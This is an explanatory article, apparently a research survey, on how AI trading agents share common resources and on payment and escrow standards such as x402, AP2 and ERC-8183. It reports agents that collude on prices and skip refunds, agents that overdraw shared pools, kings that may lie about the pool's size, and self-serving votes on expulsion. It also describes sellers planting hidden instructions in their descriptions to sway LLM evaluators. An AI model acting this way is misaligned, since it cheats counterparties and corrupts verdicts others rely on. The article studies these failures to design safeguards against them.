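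The agents in the Arena also often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. The test may therefore exaggerate how badly the same models would treat real people. But Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later proposed it anyway, so the belief that nobody would suffer can't fully explain its behavior.

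When Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, it erred in the other direction. Anthropic says employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar kiosk that December. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish until it was financially ruined. These were earlier models dealing with people who enjoyed tricking them, so they don't prove that real settings make agents kinder.

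To separate the causes, Anthropic could repeat Project Deal with half of the agents under Andon Labs' profit instruction, and Andon Labs could add a sentence about honest dealing to half of its Arena games. Both could keep everything else, including the models, the same. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world, which at least rules out imaginary customers as an explanation for how they behave.

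## Sharing a resource that can run out

When a vending-machine agent keeps goods it hasn't paid for, one supplier bears the loss. Taking too much from a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone in the group can draw on, harms more agents because the stock shrinks or collapses. Fisheries are the usual example, but trading agents may share a computing budget or an allowance of calls to an online service.

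### The GovSim lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of this problem. Five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see what everyone took and discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. In two other versions, the agents share a pasture or a river, and the arithmetic is the same.

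If the stock is h, the group catches x in total and the remainder grows by a factor g, the stock holds steady as long as

g(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h(1 − 1/g)

With g = 2, the group can take half the stock. From a full lake that is 50 tons a month, or 10 tons for each agent.

Now suppose four agents keep taking 10 tons and the fifth takes 15:

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left in the lake | After regrowth |
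|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is empty in the fourth month. The shortfall roughly doubles each month because missing fish don't breed, so even one extra ton a month would empty the lake in the sixth month. The greedy agent also does badly, since it gets at most 60 tons before the fish run out, while 10 tons a month would have brought it 120 over the year.

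### Reciprocity owed to a group

In a trust game, a sender who has been cheated can stop sending, and only the cheat loses. An agent at the lake can't withhold its restraint from the cheat alone, because that restraint benefits everyone.

Suppose an honest agent retaliates against a cheat by catching an extra ton. Next month the lake holds two tons less, and if all five agents share that loss equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The retaliator still comes out 0.6 tons ahead because of its extra catch. The other four lose 1.6 tons in total, and three quarters of that loss falls on the three agents that did nothing wrong. They may also be unable to tell that the extra catch was a punishment, since it looks exactly like cheating.

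Forgiving the cheat also reduces the honest agents' catch. If one agent takes 20 tons instead of 10 in a single month, the lake regrows to only 80. To let it refill by the following month, the group must take 30 tons instead of 50. If they split the reduction equally, the four honest agents lose 4 tons each, while the cheat is still 6 ahead. A group needs a way to penalize the cheat without depleting the resource, such as a fine, a lower catch limit or expulsion.

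### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version of the game. These are old models, and most failed at once:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

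Several of the eight models emptied the pool in the first month of every run. Much of the trouble seems to have been poor foresight. Models that were better at working out the sustainable catch, given what they expected the others to take, kept the resource going for longer. This skill accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less, although they couldn't enforce anything.

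### Scarcity and power

Later experiments suggest that newer models manage a shared resource well when it is plentiful and badly when it is scarce. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) replaced the lake with a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each played an electricity user with a surplus by day and a need for power at night. After using its own battery, each still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, or 11 kWh for the group. The agents could draw this from the reserve, add to the reserve by day, or cut their own demand. They couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken, and each was told to keep its own power on for the whole run.

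The experimenters changed only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models kept it healthy when it could regain 11 kWh or more per round, but overdrew it when the maximum was 10 kWh. When the maximum was 9.17 kWh, the reserve was practically empty before the end in 29 of 30 runs. The difference between 11 and 9.17 kWh is less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent, about 5% of what each used in a night.

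Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the present one, but would drain it much as the models did if they valued it at 90%. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve. They acted like impatient users, though they may just have misjudged how the reserve refills. More reasoning effort helped Gemini considerably but not GPT or Grok.

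The same short-sightedness appears when one agent has more power than the others. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubles each round, up to $120 again. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever remains. In the equal version, all four choose at once. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, and a "king" also has no limit on how much it can take. In the harshest version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and may lie. The table covers six of the eleven models:

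| Game | Average fall in survival rate compared with equal power |
|---|---|
| Boss | 53.3% |
| King | 76.7% |
| King who reports the size of the pool | 86.7% |

Across all eleven models, the fall reached 87.3%. The last mover is much like the receiver in a trust game, because the others have already left money in the pool and depend on the last mover not to take everything.

Taking everything is usually a poor decision even for the king. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that also takes $15 earns 20 points and can do so again next round. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. Yet as king, GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left and never got past the first round. GPT-5 kept the pool from running out in every run where the agents were equals or had a boss, but in no run with a king. GPT-4o survived every run with a king, and in at least one of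 them the king took little until the last round, then took a large share. That fits the rule that players in a repeated game have no reason to hold back in the final round.

### Larger groups

Patience becomes harder to rely on as a group grows. If n agents share the lake equally, each catches 50/n tons a month. An agent that instead takes everything the others leave gets 50 + 50/n tons once. If it values next month's catch at δ times this month's, restraint pays at least as well when

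(50/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 50/n, or δ ≥ n/(n + 1)

For five agents, δ must be at least 0.83, and for 64 it must be at least 0.985. The minimum rises with group size because each agent gets a smaller share of the future benefits it would destroy by depleting the resource.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every decision would be expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs. They told the models to favor either the group's welfare or the agent's own. The programs played 20 rounds of a resource game in which they could see only how many others had held back, not which ones.

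In another simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. When they played in groups of four, welfare settled at 91% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, and 56% of users kept the cooperative instruction. In groups of 64, welfare was 15% and only 19% kept it. Some of the small groups happened to contain only cooperative agents, which earned enough for other users to copy them, but large groups almost never contain only cooperative agents. Real users also choose agents for reasons other than profit, so the simulation is better evidence of which way profit pushes users than of where a real market would end up.

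### Whether agents adapt to one another

Reciprocity requires an agent to respond to what the others do. An agent that always takes a fair share looks reciprocal among copies of itself, but it would behave the same way among cheats. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separates reciprocity from this fixed behavior in a game about preventing a shared loss. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Contributing a fair share of 20 units each meets the target and leaves every player with 20, while each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes, so the target is worth meeting only if p is above one half.

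Four of the five models paid roughly a fair share at every positive level of risk. They also paid when paying could not help them. The table shows the average total paid. In every column, a player who cared only about its own money would pay nothing.

| Model | No risk of loss | No risk, told that only its own payoff matters | Five partners who never pay | Five partners who always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
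| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Most of the models adapted to their partners, but crudely. Claude, Gemini and GPT largely stopped paying once the outcome was settled. Qwen trusted too much, giving three quarters of its money to a pool that was already certain to fail because five others paid nothing. For every model except Grok, the partners' conduct explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while the size of the risk explained almost nothing. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT could mostly say which choice paid better at a given risk, but knowing this didn't change what they paid.

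Paying exactly a fair share also leaves a group with no margin if one player pays less. Groups of Gemini agents met the target every time, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, they met it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and those two missing units were enough to expose all six players to the loss. Groups of Claude agents paid slightly more than they had to, so they could still meet the target with a Qwen agent among them.

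An agent's choices might also depend on who it thinks the other players are. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a pot, which grew by 60% before they split it equally. Each point in the pot returns only 0.8 points to the player who contributes it, so a selfish player keeps everything. But if an agent believes its copy will choose as it does, it can expect 16 points from contributing everything and only 10 from contributing nothing.

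The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, so the claim that each model was playing itself was false. When both players had selfish instructions, all four models contributed 2 to 3 points more if they believed the claim, which fits the reasoning about copies. But when both had instructions to put the group first, all four contributed less if they believed it, which that reasoning can't explain.

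The effect shrank or reversed when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and no longer reminded the models each round whom they were playing. Most differences fell below one point, and GPT-4o and Sonnet mostly gave less to a supposed copy. In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. Sonnet with group-minded instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing copies of itself, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The models are old, but the inconsistent results are reason enough not to build a shared pool that depends on copies cooperating. In practice, an agent would also need a way to check a stranger's claim to be running on the same model.

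### Rules that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents at the lake make laws. They proposed rules as short programs, a checker tested each one, and those that won a majority vote took effect automatically and stayed in force. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Each of the five agents needed 7 tons of fish a round and dropped out if its catch and savings fell short. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each played five runs per condition.

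When the lake could supply 50 tons a round against a need of 35, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0% with laws. This gain is promising but uncertain, because the p-value was 0.035 before correction for the six comparisons Rehm made and 0.211 after it.

In the harshest condition, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. Laws then made no significant difference (2.5% of runs succeeded with them and none without). The agents did propose ways out, as the pass rates across all conditions show:

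| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would apply only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm then put different versions of one expulsion law to a vote. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent that would be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in the future. Qwen 3.5 122B supported expulsion bills it had proposed 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they turned out to remove Qwen itself.

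A reserve of 100 tons in a common treasury helped more than lawmaking alone. In the harshest condition, 27.5% of runs with the reserve succeeded, nearly all with all five agents still present. Letting the models reason at length raised success by the same amount, but every group that succeeded this way survived by losing agents. The difference matters to a firm whose agent depends on a shared pool, because its own agent might be one of those lost.

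### Shared API credits

An API is the interface through which one program requests a service from another, and providers usually limit how many requests a customer can make. Willis and colleagues describe many assistants sharing one such allowance. Each can use it heavily for its own user or hold back, but if too many use it heavily, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants don't know each other and can't negotiate. AI companies' crawlers have already caused a similar problem by accident, overloading some small code-hosting sites and taking them offline while racing to collect training data.

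Suppose ten firms' agents share 100,000 prepaid credits a month, which they use to check suppliers. Nine of the agents each use credits at a rate of 10,000 a month. The tenth has a fault that makes it repeat failed requests, so it uses them at a rate of 40,000 a month. The credits run out on day 24 of a 30-day month, and for the last week no agent can check a supplier. By then the faulty agent has used about 31,000 credits and each of the others about 7,700. Nobody intended any harm, and the other nine can't solve the problem by retaliating, because using more credits themselves would only make the credits run out sooner.

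A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two, but unused credits don't multiply, so saving them helps only if somebody needs them more later. Running out of credits is also temporary, because the pool is full again when the firms buy next month's credits, whereas an empty lake stays empty. GovSim may therefore overstate how much a single bad month would harm the firms.

### Quotas, communication and punishment

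A quota solves the credit problem most directly. If each agent can spend at most 10,000 credits, the faulty one runs out on the eighth day and the other nine are unaffected. The agents don't need to trust each other, because the software refuses any request over the limit. The drawback is that one agent's credits can sit unused while another has run out.

Even an unenforced limit can help agents that don't know how much is safe to take. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory that stated the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would fall if everyone exceeded it. Groups survived four months longer on average, the clearest improvement in any of these experiments. The researchers present the sentence as a form of moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also saved agents from having to calculate the limit,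 and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of moral reasoning. In Rehm's lake, agents proposed and passed catch limits more often than any other type of law, but they also passed welfare payments and other laws, so the gain in survival can't be attributed to limits alone.

A good quota leaves some slack in case an agent exceeds it. If the five agents at the lake are each limited to 9 tons a month instead of 10, one of them can take 14 every month without reducing the stock, provided the others keep to the limit. When all five keep to it, the group takes 5 tons a month less than it could.

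There is decent but narrower evidence that communication helps. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by 22%. They tested this only on the four models that survived in more than 10% of runs, so the result doesn't show that talking would help weaker models survive. Most of the conversations settled on a limit at or below the sustainable catch, so talking seems to have helped largely by producing an informal quota. Agents with different goals can also easily go back on what they announce, as Shi and colleagues found in the diner's dilemma.

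The evidence on punishment is the thinnest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that human communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated offences, but none of these experiments tests such penalties on their own. Expulsion in Rehm's lake was mostly a way to reduce demand, and the expelled agent had not necessarily cheated. The votes do show that agents are reluctant to act against a named member, so a group that has to vote on each punishment may seldom punish. Penalties agreed in advance and collected automatically look more promising, since contracts with such penalties brought players close to full cooperation in CoopEval's public goods game.

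Who can set a quota or a penalty depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A firm that runs every agent using the credits can impose limits. Ten firms that share a pool have to agree on the limits and on who enforces them. There is no central authority on the open internet, so the owner of a small website can block requests to their server but can't make the crawlers agree to share it.

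## Paying first, delivering first and escrow

Payment software can reduce how much two trading agents have to trust each other, much as a quota does for agents that share a pool. It sets who hands over what first and who holds the money in the meantime.

### One purchase through x402

x402 is an open standard, started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, that lets a program pay for something on the web in the course of asking for it. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a long-dormant web status code. Buyers usually pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

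Suppose the retailer's agent orders 100 translated descriptions for 10 cents, and producing them costs the translation firm 4 cents. In the typical flow described in Coinbase's *x402*, the purchase goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Who could lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The retailer's agent asks for the translations | Nobody |
| Price | The firm's server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay | Nobody |
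| Retry with payment | The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed permission to take 10 cents | The retailer |
| Check | The server, or a service called a facilitator, checks that the signed payment is valid | The retailer |
| Work | The firm translates | Both |
| Settlement | The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain | Both until the blockchain confirms it, then only the retailer |
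| Delivery | The server sends the translations and a receipt | The retailer, if the translations are bad |

Once the retailer's agent sends the signed payment, the retailer could lose 10 cents, because the firm could collect the money without translating anything. The firm risks working unpaid from the moment it starts until the blockchain confirms the payment, because a payment that passed the check can still fail at settlement if the agent has spent the money elsewhere. The standard lets sellers change the order, so a cautious firm can settle the payment before starting work. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, criticize x402 for making buyers pay before they receive anything. Buyers do pay before delivery, although in the typical flow the seller does the work before it collects the payment.

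The facilitator checks the buyer's signed payment and passes it on, but never holds the money as an escrow agent would, according to documentation from Cloudflare, which supports x402. x402 also has no standard way to get a refund. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a proposal for tracking these payments, notes that the base specification defines three messages (the price, the signed payment and the confirmation) but no stages for what may follow, such as a reversal.

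x402's batch settlement uses a contract that its documentation calls an escrow. The buyer deposits money once and then signs a voucher with each request, and each voucher raises the total that the seller may claim. The deposit assures the seller that the money exists, but nobody checks the work before the seller claims it, so this isn't escrow in the usual sense. BankofAI, which publishes x402 software, also lists a scheme called auth-capture, named after the card industry's practice of reserving a sum and collecting it later. Support for x402 doesn't mean that anyone will hold the money back, so a buyer's agent has to check which scheme a seller offers.

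### What a signed mandate proves

Sellers and banks also need to know whether an agent had permission to spend its principal's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed documents called mandates. In the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may place a particular order. A payment mandate proves to the wallet provider, the payment network and the merchant's payment processor that the agent may pay for it. Both mandates are tied to a copy of the order that the merchant has signed, so neither side can later change the item or the price unnoticed.

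If the principal is present, they sign the final order themselves. If they are away, they sign limits in advance, such as "at most $10 for translating these descriptions", and the agent signs the final order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the order against those limits. Ordinary code has to make these checks, and the principal has to sign on a screen that no language model controls.

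The limits cap what an over-trusting agent can lose, but the agent can still buy from a dishonest seller within the cap, and the mandates for that purchase would be valid. AP2 also requires receipts, but these record only that the merchant accepted the order and the processor accepted the payment, not that the translations arrived.

An earlier version of AP2 covers merchants who take the money and deliver nothing. It suggests using as evidence the mandate, the payment confirmation and the lack of any confirmation that the merchant shipped the goods. This should work when a pair of shoes never arrives, but it is less useful when a firm sends ten thousand bad translations, because the firm can easily show that it sent something. The mandate can even count against a buyer who approved an order for the wrong item, because it is signed proof of that approval. AP2 leaves each payment network to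 decide who bears the loss.

### How ERC-8183 holds the money

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for actual escrow on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It is still a draft. A client creates a job, a provider does the work, and an evaluator, whom the client names at the start, decides whether the provider gets paid. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, holds the money and moves it only as these rules allow:

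| State of the job | Where the money is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | Either side proposes a price; the client pays in or cancels |
| Funded | In the contract | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | In the contract | The evaluator approves or rejects the work |
| Completed | With the provider, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | With the client | Nothing |
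| Expired | With the client | Nothing |

A job that is still funded or submitted at its deadline expires once somebody triggers the refund. The standard recommends letting anyone do this. In the translation deal, the retailer's agent would pay $10 into the contract, where the firm could see it before starting work. The firm would receive the money only after the evaluator approved, and the retailer couldn't withdraw it at will in the meantime.

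The firm can still lose in several ways. The evaluator can reject the job before the firm submits anything, when the firm may already have spent the $4. The evaluator's decision is final. If the evaluator does nothing until the deadline, the retailer gets a full refund even if the firm has submitted its work, and the contract doesn't make the retailer return the translations. The retailer may also name itself as evaluator, in which case the firm is delivering first and trusting the retailer to pay.

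Hooks, optional programs that run before and after most steps and can block them, create a less obvious risk. The client chooses the hook, so a dishonest client could pick one that blocks approval until the deadline and then claim the refund, which no hook can block. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious hook can stop valid actions, and they advise clients to audit the hook, but the provider has at least as much reason to do so.

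Using the sample code published with the standard means trusting another party, the contract's administrator, who can replace its code and raise the fees on jobs that clients have already funded until the fees consume the whole payment. The written standard also requires the client to state the expected price when it pays in, so that the provider can't raise it at the last moment, but the sample code omits this safeguard.

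In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant asked why the client can't release the money itself once it is satisfied. This would save time and couldn't hurt the provider. The main danger would be to the client, because a persuasive seller might talk its agent into paying early.

### When honest work pays

Escrow gives the seller a reason to work only if the evaluator can tell good work from bad. Let p be the price and c the cost of doing the job properly, and suppose that bad work costs nothing. The evaluator approves bad work with probability a and rejects good work with probability b. The seller's expected profits are then:

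- honest work: (1 − b)p − c
- bad work: ap

Honest work pays at least as well when

p(1 − a − b) ≥ c

Suppose the translation firm now spends $6 on a careful job because a second model checks every description. The price is still $10, and the evaluator rejects one good job in ten.

| Chance that bad work passes (a) | Profit from honest work | Profit from bad work | p(1 − a − b) | Better choice for the firm |
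|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $3 | $1 | $8 | deliver |
| 0.4 | $3 | $4 | $5 | cheat |

The firm switches when *a* rises above 0.3. Its profit from honest work is the same in both rows, so a careless evaluator does harm by making bad work more profitable.

Paying more can make up for a poor evaluator. The lowest price that keeps the firm honest is c/(1 − a − b), which is $7.50 when a is 0.1 and $12 when a is 0.4. The better evaluator would be worth up to $4.50 per job to the retailer. If a + b is 1 or more, the verdict carries no useful information and no price is high enough.

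A deposit that the seller forfeits on rejection is usually cheaper. With a deposit of s, the condition becomes (p + s)(1 − a − b) ≥ c, so at a price of $10 and a = 0.4, a deposit of $2 is enough. An honest firm loses only 20 cents of it on average, through mistaken rejections. A deposit also discourages sellers who can't do good work at all, who would otherwise gain from trying whenever a is above zero. ERC-8183 doesn't require a deposit from the provider, though a hook could collect one.

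The provider also gets nothing if the evaluator misses the deadline. If that happens in a share q of jobs, whatever the quality of the work, the condition becomes p(1 − q)(1 − a − b) ≥ c. With a and b both at 0.1, the firm in the example stops working honestly once the evaluator misses more than a quarter of its deadlines.

### How an evaluator can be corrupted

With escrow, the traders no longer have to trust each other with the payment, but both have to trust the evaluator. An evaluator that secretly belongs to the client can reject good work, which raises b, and one that secretly belongs to the provider can approve bad work, which raises a. Either side can also bribe an independent evaluator. If the evaluator is a language model, the provider can hide instructions to it in the work, as dishonest sellers in Microsoft's marketplace did in their descriptions.

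An evaluator can be biased even if nobody bribes it. In the sample code for ERC-8183, the evaluator can earn a percentage of the payment if it approves the work but nothing if it rejects it. This gives it a reason to approve bad work, and it also saves time and computing if it approves everything without checking. A flat fee for either verdict would remove the financial reward for approval, but not the incentive to skip checking.

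A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* described a scheme in which evaluators must put up a stake, wait through a warm-up period and accept jobs assigned at random. The stake and the wait make it harder to create throwaway evaluators, and random assignment stops the client from choosing a friend. The stake deters bribery only if the expected loss exceeds the bribe. If corrupt evaluators are caught one time in 20, it takes a stake of more than $200 to deter a $10 bribe. The scheme also needs a person or program to decide when an evaluator was wrong, and that judge can be corrupted too.

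### Paying in instalments

A buyer can limit its losses without an evaluator by splitting the job. Suppose the retailer divides its ten thousand descriptions into ten batches at $1 each and stops after the first bad batch. If it pays before each batch, it can lose at most $1 instead of $10. The firm risks 60 cents of work instead of $6 if it delivers each batch before being paid.

Smaller batches mean more payments and more checking. If there is a 5% chance that the firm will take an instalment and disappear, and each payment and check together cost a cent, the expected cost of splitting a $10 job into n instalments is 50/n + n cents. Seven instalments are best, at about 14 cents, compared with 51 cents for paying everything at once. This works only for jobs whose parts are useful and can be checked on their own, so a legal opinion with one conclusion at the end is hard to buy in instalments.

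Instalments also make a weak evaluator more effective. In the earlier case, bad work passed 40% of the time, and the firm earned $4 by cheating but $3 by working. If each of the ten batches goes through escrow separately and the deal ends at the first rejection, a firm that always cheats gets the first dollar with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.4², and so on, which averages about 67 cents in total. A firm that always works honestly averages about $1.95. The most profitable plan is to do nine batches properly and cheat on the last, for about $1.99, because by then the firm has no further batches to lose. Paying $1.20 for the last batch would remove the gain from cheating on it.

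This depends on the evaluator's mistakes being independent. If it overlooks the same fault every time, a firm that gets one bad batch past it will get all ten past it. The honest firm also earns less than the $3 it would make from a single job, because one mistaken rejection ends the deal. The retailer could reduce this loss by continuing after a first rejection.

Batch settlement in x402 suits this approach because the buyer can stop signing vouchers as soon as the service gets worse. An ERC-8183 job pays only once, so ten batches need ten jobs. Another suggestion in the discussion of *ERC-8183* was to support linked jobs for work done in stages.

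### Proof before payment or a refund afterwards

Goenka and colleagues propose TessPay, a design in which the seller must prove that it did the job before it gets paid. A contract specifies in advance what evidence the job must produce, such as an order receipt. The buyer's money stays in escrow while the seller's agent works, and a verification service releases it only if the evidence passes. Some evidence comes from tools that can prove what a website sent, and some from secure hardware that can prove which program ran. For other facts, a group of independent checkers has to agree.

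TessPay suits tasks with a definite result, such as booking a ticket. It helps less with translations, because secure hardware can prove that a particular model processed the file but not that the result reads well. The parties also have to trust the hardware maker, the checkers and whoever wrote the test. Goenka and colleagues assess TessPay's security by threat modelling, a systematic search for possible attacks, which can't show how often bad work would pass.

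Card payments protect the buyer by allowing a dispute after the money has moved. This puts more of the risk on the seller, because a dishonest buyer can keep good work and claim that it never arrived. AP2's mandates help sellers fight disputes in which the buyer falsely denies having authorized the purchase. In October 2026, Mastercard presented its own service for payments between agents, Agent Pay for Machines, in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). An ordinary cardholder's right to dispute a charge may not apply to such payments, so a firm needs to know the service's own terms on refunds and on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

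| System | Who decides whether the work is good enough | How the buyer can get its money back |
|---|---|---|
| x402, fixed price | Nobody | If the seller chooses to return it |
| x402, batch settlement | Nobody, but the buyer can stop signing | If the seller chooses to return what it has claimed |
| AP2 with a card | The payment network, after a dispute | Through the network's dispute process |
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator | By rejection or expiry, but not after approval |
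| TessPay | A verification service, using evidence fixed in advance | If the evidence fails, before the seller is paid |

Liability matters most when the protection fails. If an ERC-8183 evaluator wrongly approves the translations, the contract offers no further remedy, and the retailer would have to find the firm and sue it. A payment network, by contrast, has rules assigning the loss to a merchant, a bank or a customer. The earlier version of AP2 sensibly aims to make a real person or company responsible in nearly every case. But disputing 10 cents of translations isn't worth the effort. For purchases that small, stopping after the first bad batch is probably the better protection.

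### How agents behave under escrow

There are very few experiments on how language-model agents behave under escrow, and nobody seems to have tested the agents with a contract like ERC-8183 and an evaluator that makes mistakes. The closest experiments, on contracts in CoopEval and warrants in TruthMarketTwin, had nearly perfect enforcement.

These experiments give conflicting hints about what would happen. The newer models in CoopEval mostly chose whatever paid best, which suggests that they would start cheating once *a* passed 0.3 in the translation example. But some GPT-5.1 experts in Erlei and Meub's market planned to cheat even when they had no financial reason to, so the formula may predict too much honesty. Buyers might also pay for evaluators they don't need, since most of the models that Chu and Huang tested paid for unnecessary checks.

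A direct test would be fairly cheap. An experimenter could offer seller agents the $10 job at several values of *a* between 0.1 and 0.5 and find the point at which they stop doing the work. The experimenter could tell half of the sellers the value of *a* and leave the rest to learn it from experience, as real sellers would.

### How much genuine trade there is

x402 has plenty of institutional support. According to PYMNTS's *40 Finance and Tech Giants Unite to Standardize Agentic Payments*, the Linux Foundation announced in July 2026 that 40 organizations had joined a new body to govern it. The usage figures are impressive too. Conference slides from OSS Korea's *x402* (2026) give 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days.

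Most of the payments, however, are not evidence of trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that carries much of this activity, between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The researchers traced where each payer's money came from and where it went afterwards, and sorted the payments into three groups:

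| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the recipient was outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded them. Ling and colleagues don't accuse the operators of fraud, since a company that manages wallets for its customers could produce a similar pattern. But payments within one group aren't evidence of independent trade.

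Genuine trade could be between $187,861 and $20.3 million over the 280 days, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure counts unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The higher figure counts everything the researchers couldn't prove fictitious, and falls to $12.8 million without internal payments. The lower figure could be too high, because a payer with no visible link to a seller may still be working with it, or too low, because some real sellers may not appear in the catalogue. The blockchain doesn't record whether the seller delivered anything, or whether a language model or a simple script made the purchase.

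Few listed sellers earn much. The catalogue held 25,163 offers on Base in June 2026, but they had only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. There is no comparable census of escrow under ERC-8183.

Inflating the number of payments is cheap because the facilitator usually pays the blockchain's fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. When the largest facilitator began charging for settlements in January 2026, the number of payments had its largest lasting fall, although some of the biggest operators were winding down around the same time. Websites that rank services by their number of payments give operators a reason to inflate it. A thousand payments from a seller to itself would incur about $2.60 in fees, and a buyer's agent that relied on such a ranking could mistake them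 for payments from a thousand customers.

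## Public reputation registries for agents

A buyer's agent that can't rely on payment counts could check a public registry for what earlier customers thought of a seller. Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms in CoopEval, even though every record there was true. Records in a public registry may be false, since almost anyone can add to it.

### What ERC-8004 records

In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for public registries in which agents from different firms can find and assess each other. The first contracts went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, although the standard is still a draft. It defines three registries:

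- **Identity:** each agent gets a number and a token, which can link to a file that lists its services and how to reach them.
- **Reputation:** customers submit a number with optional labels, such as "uptime". They can attach proof that they paid, but they don't have to. The agent's owner and authorized operators can't rate it, but anyone else can.
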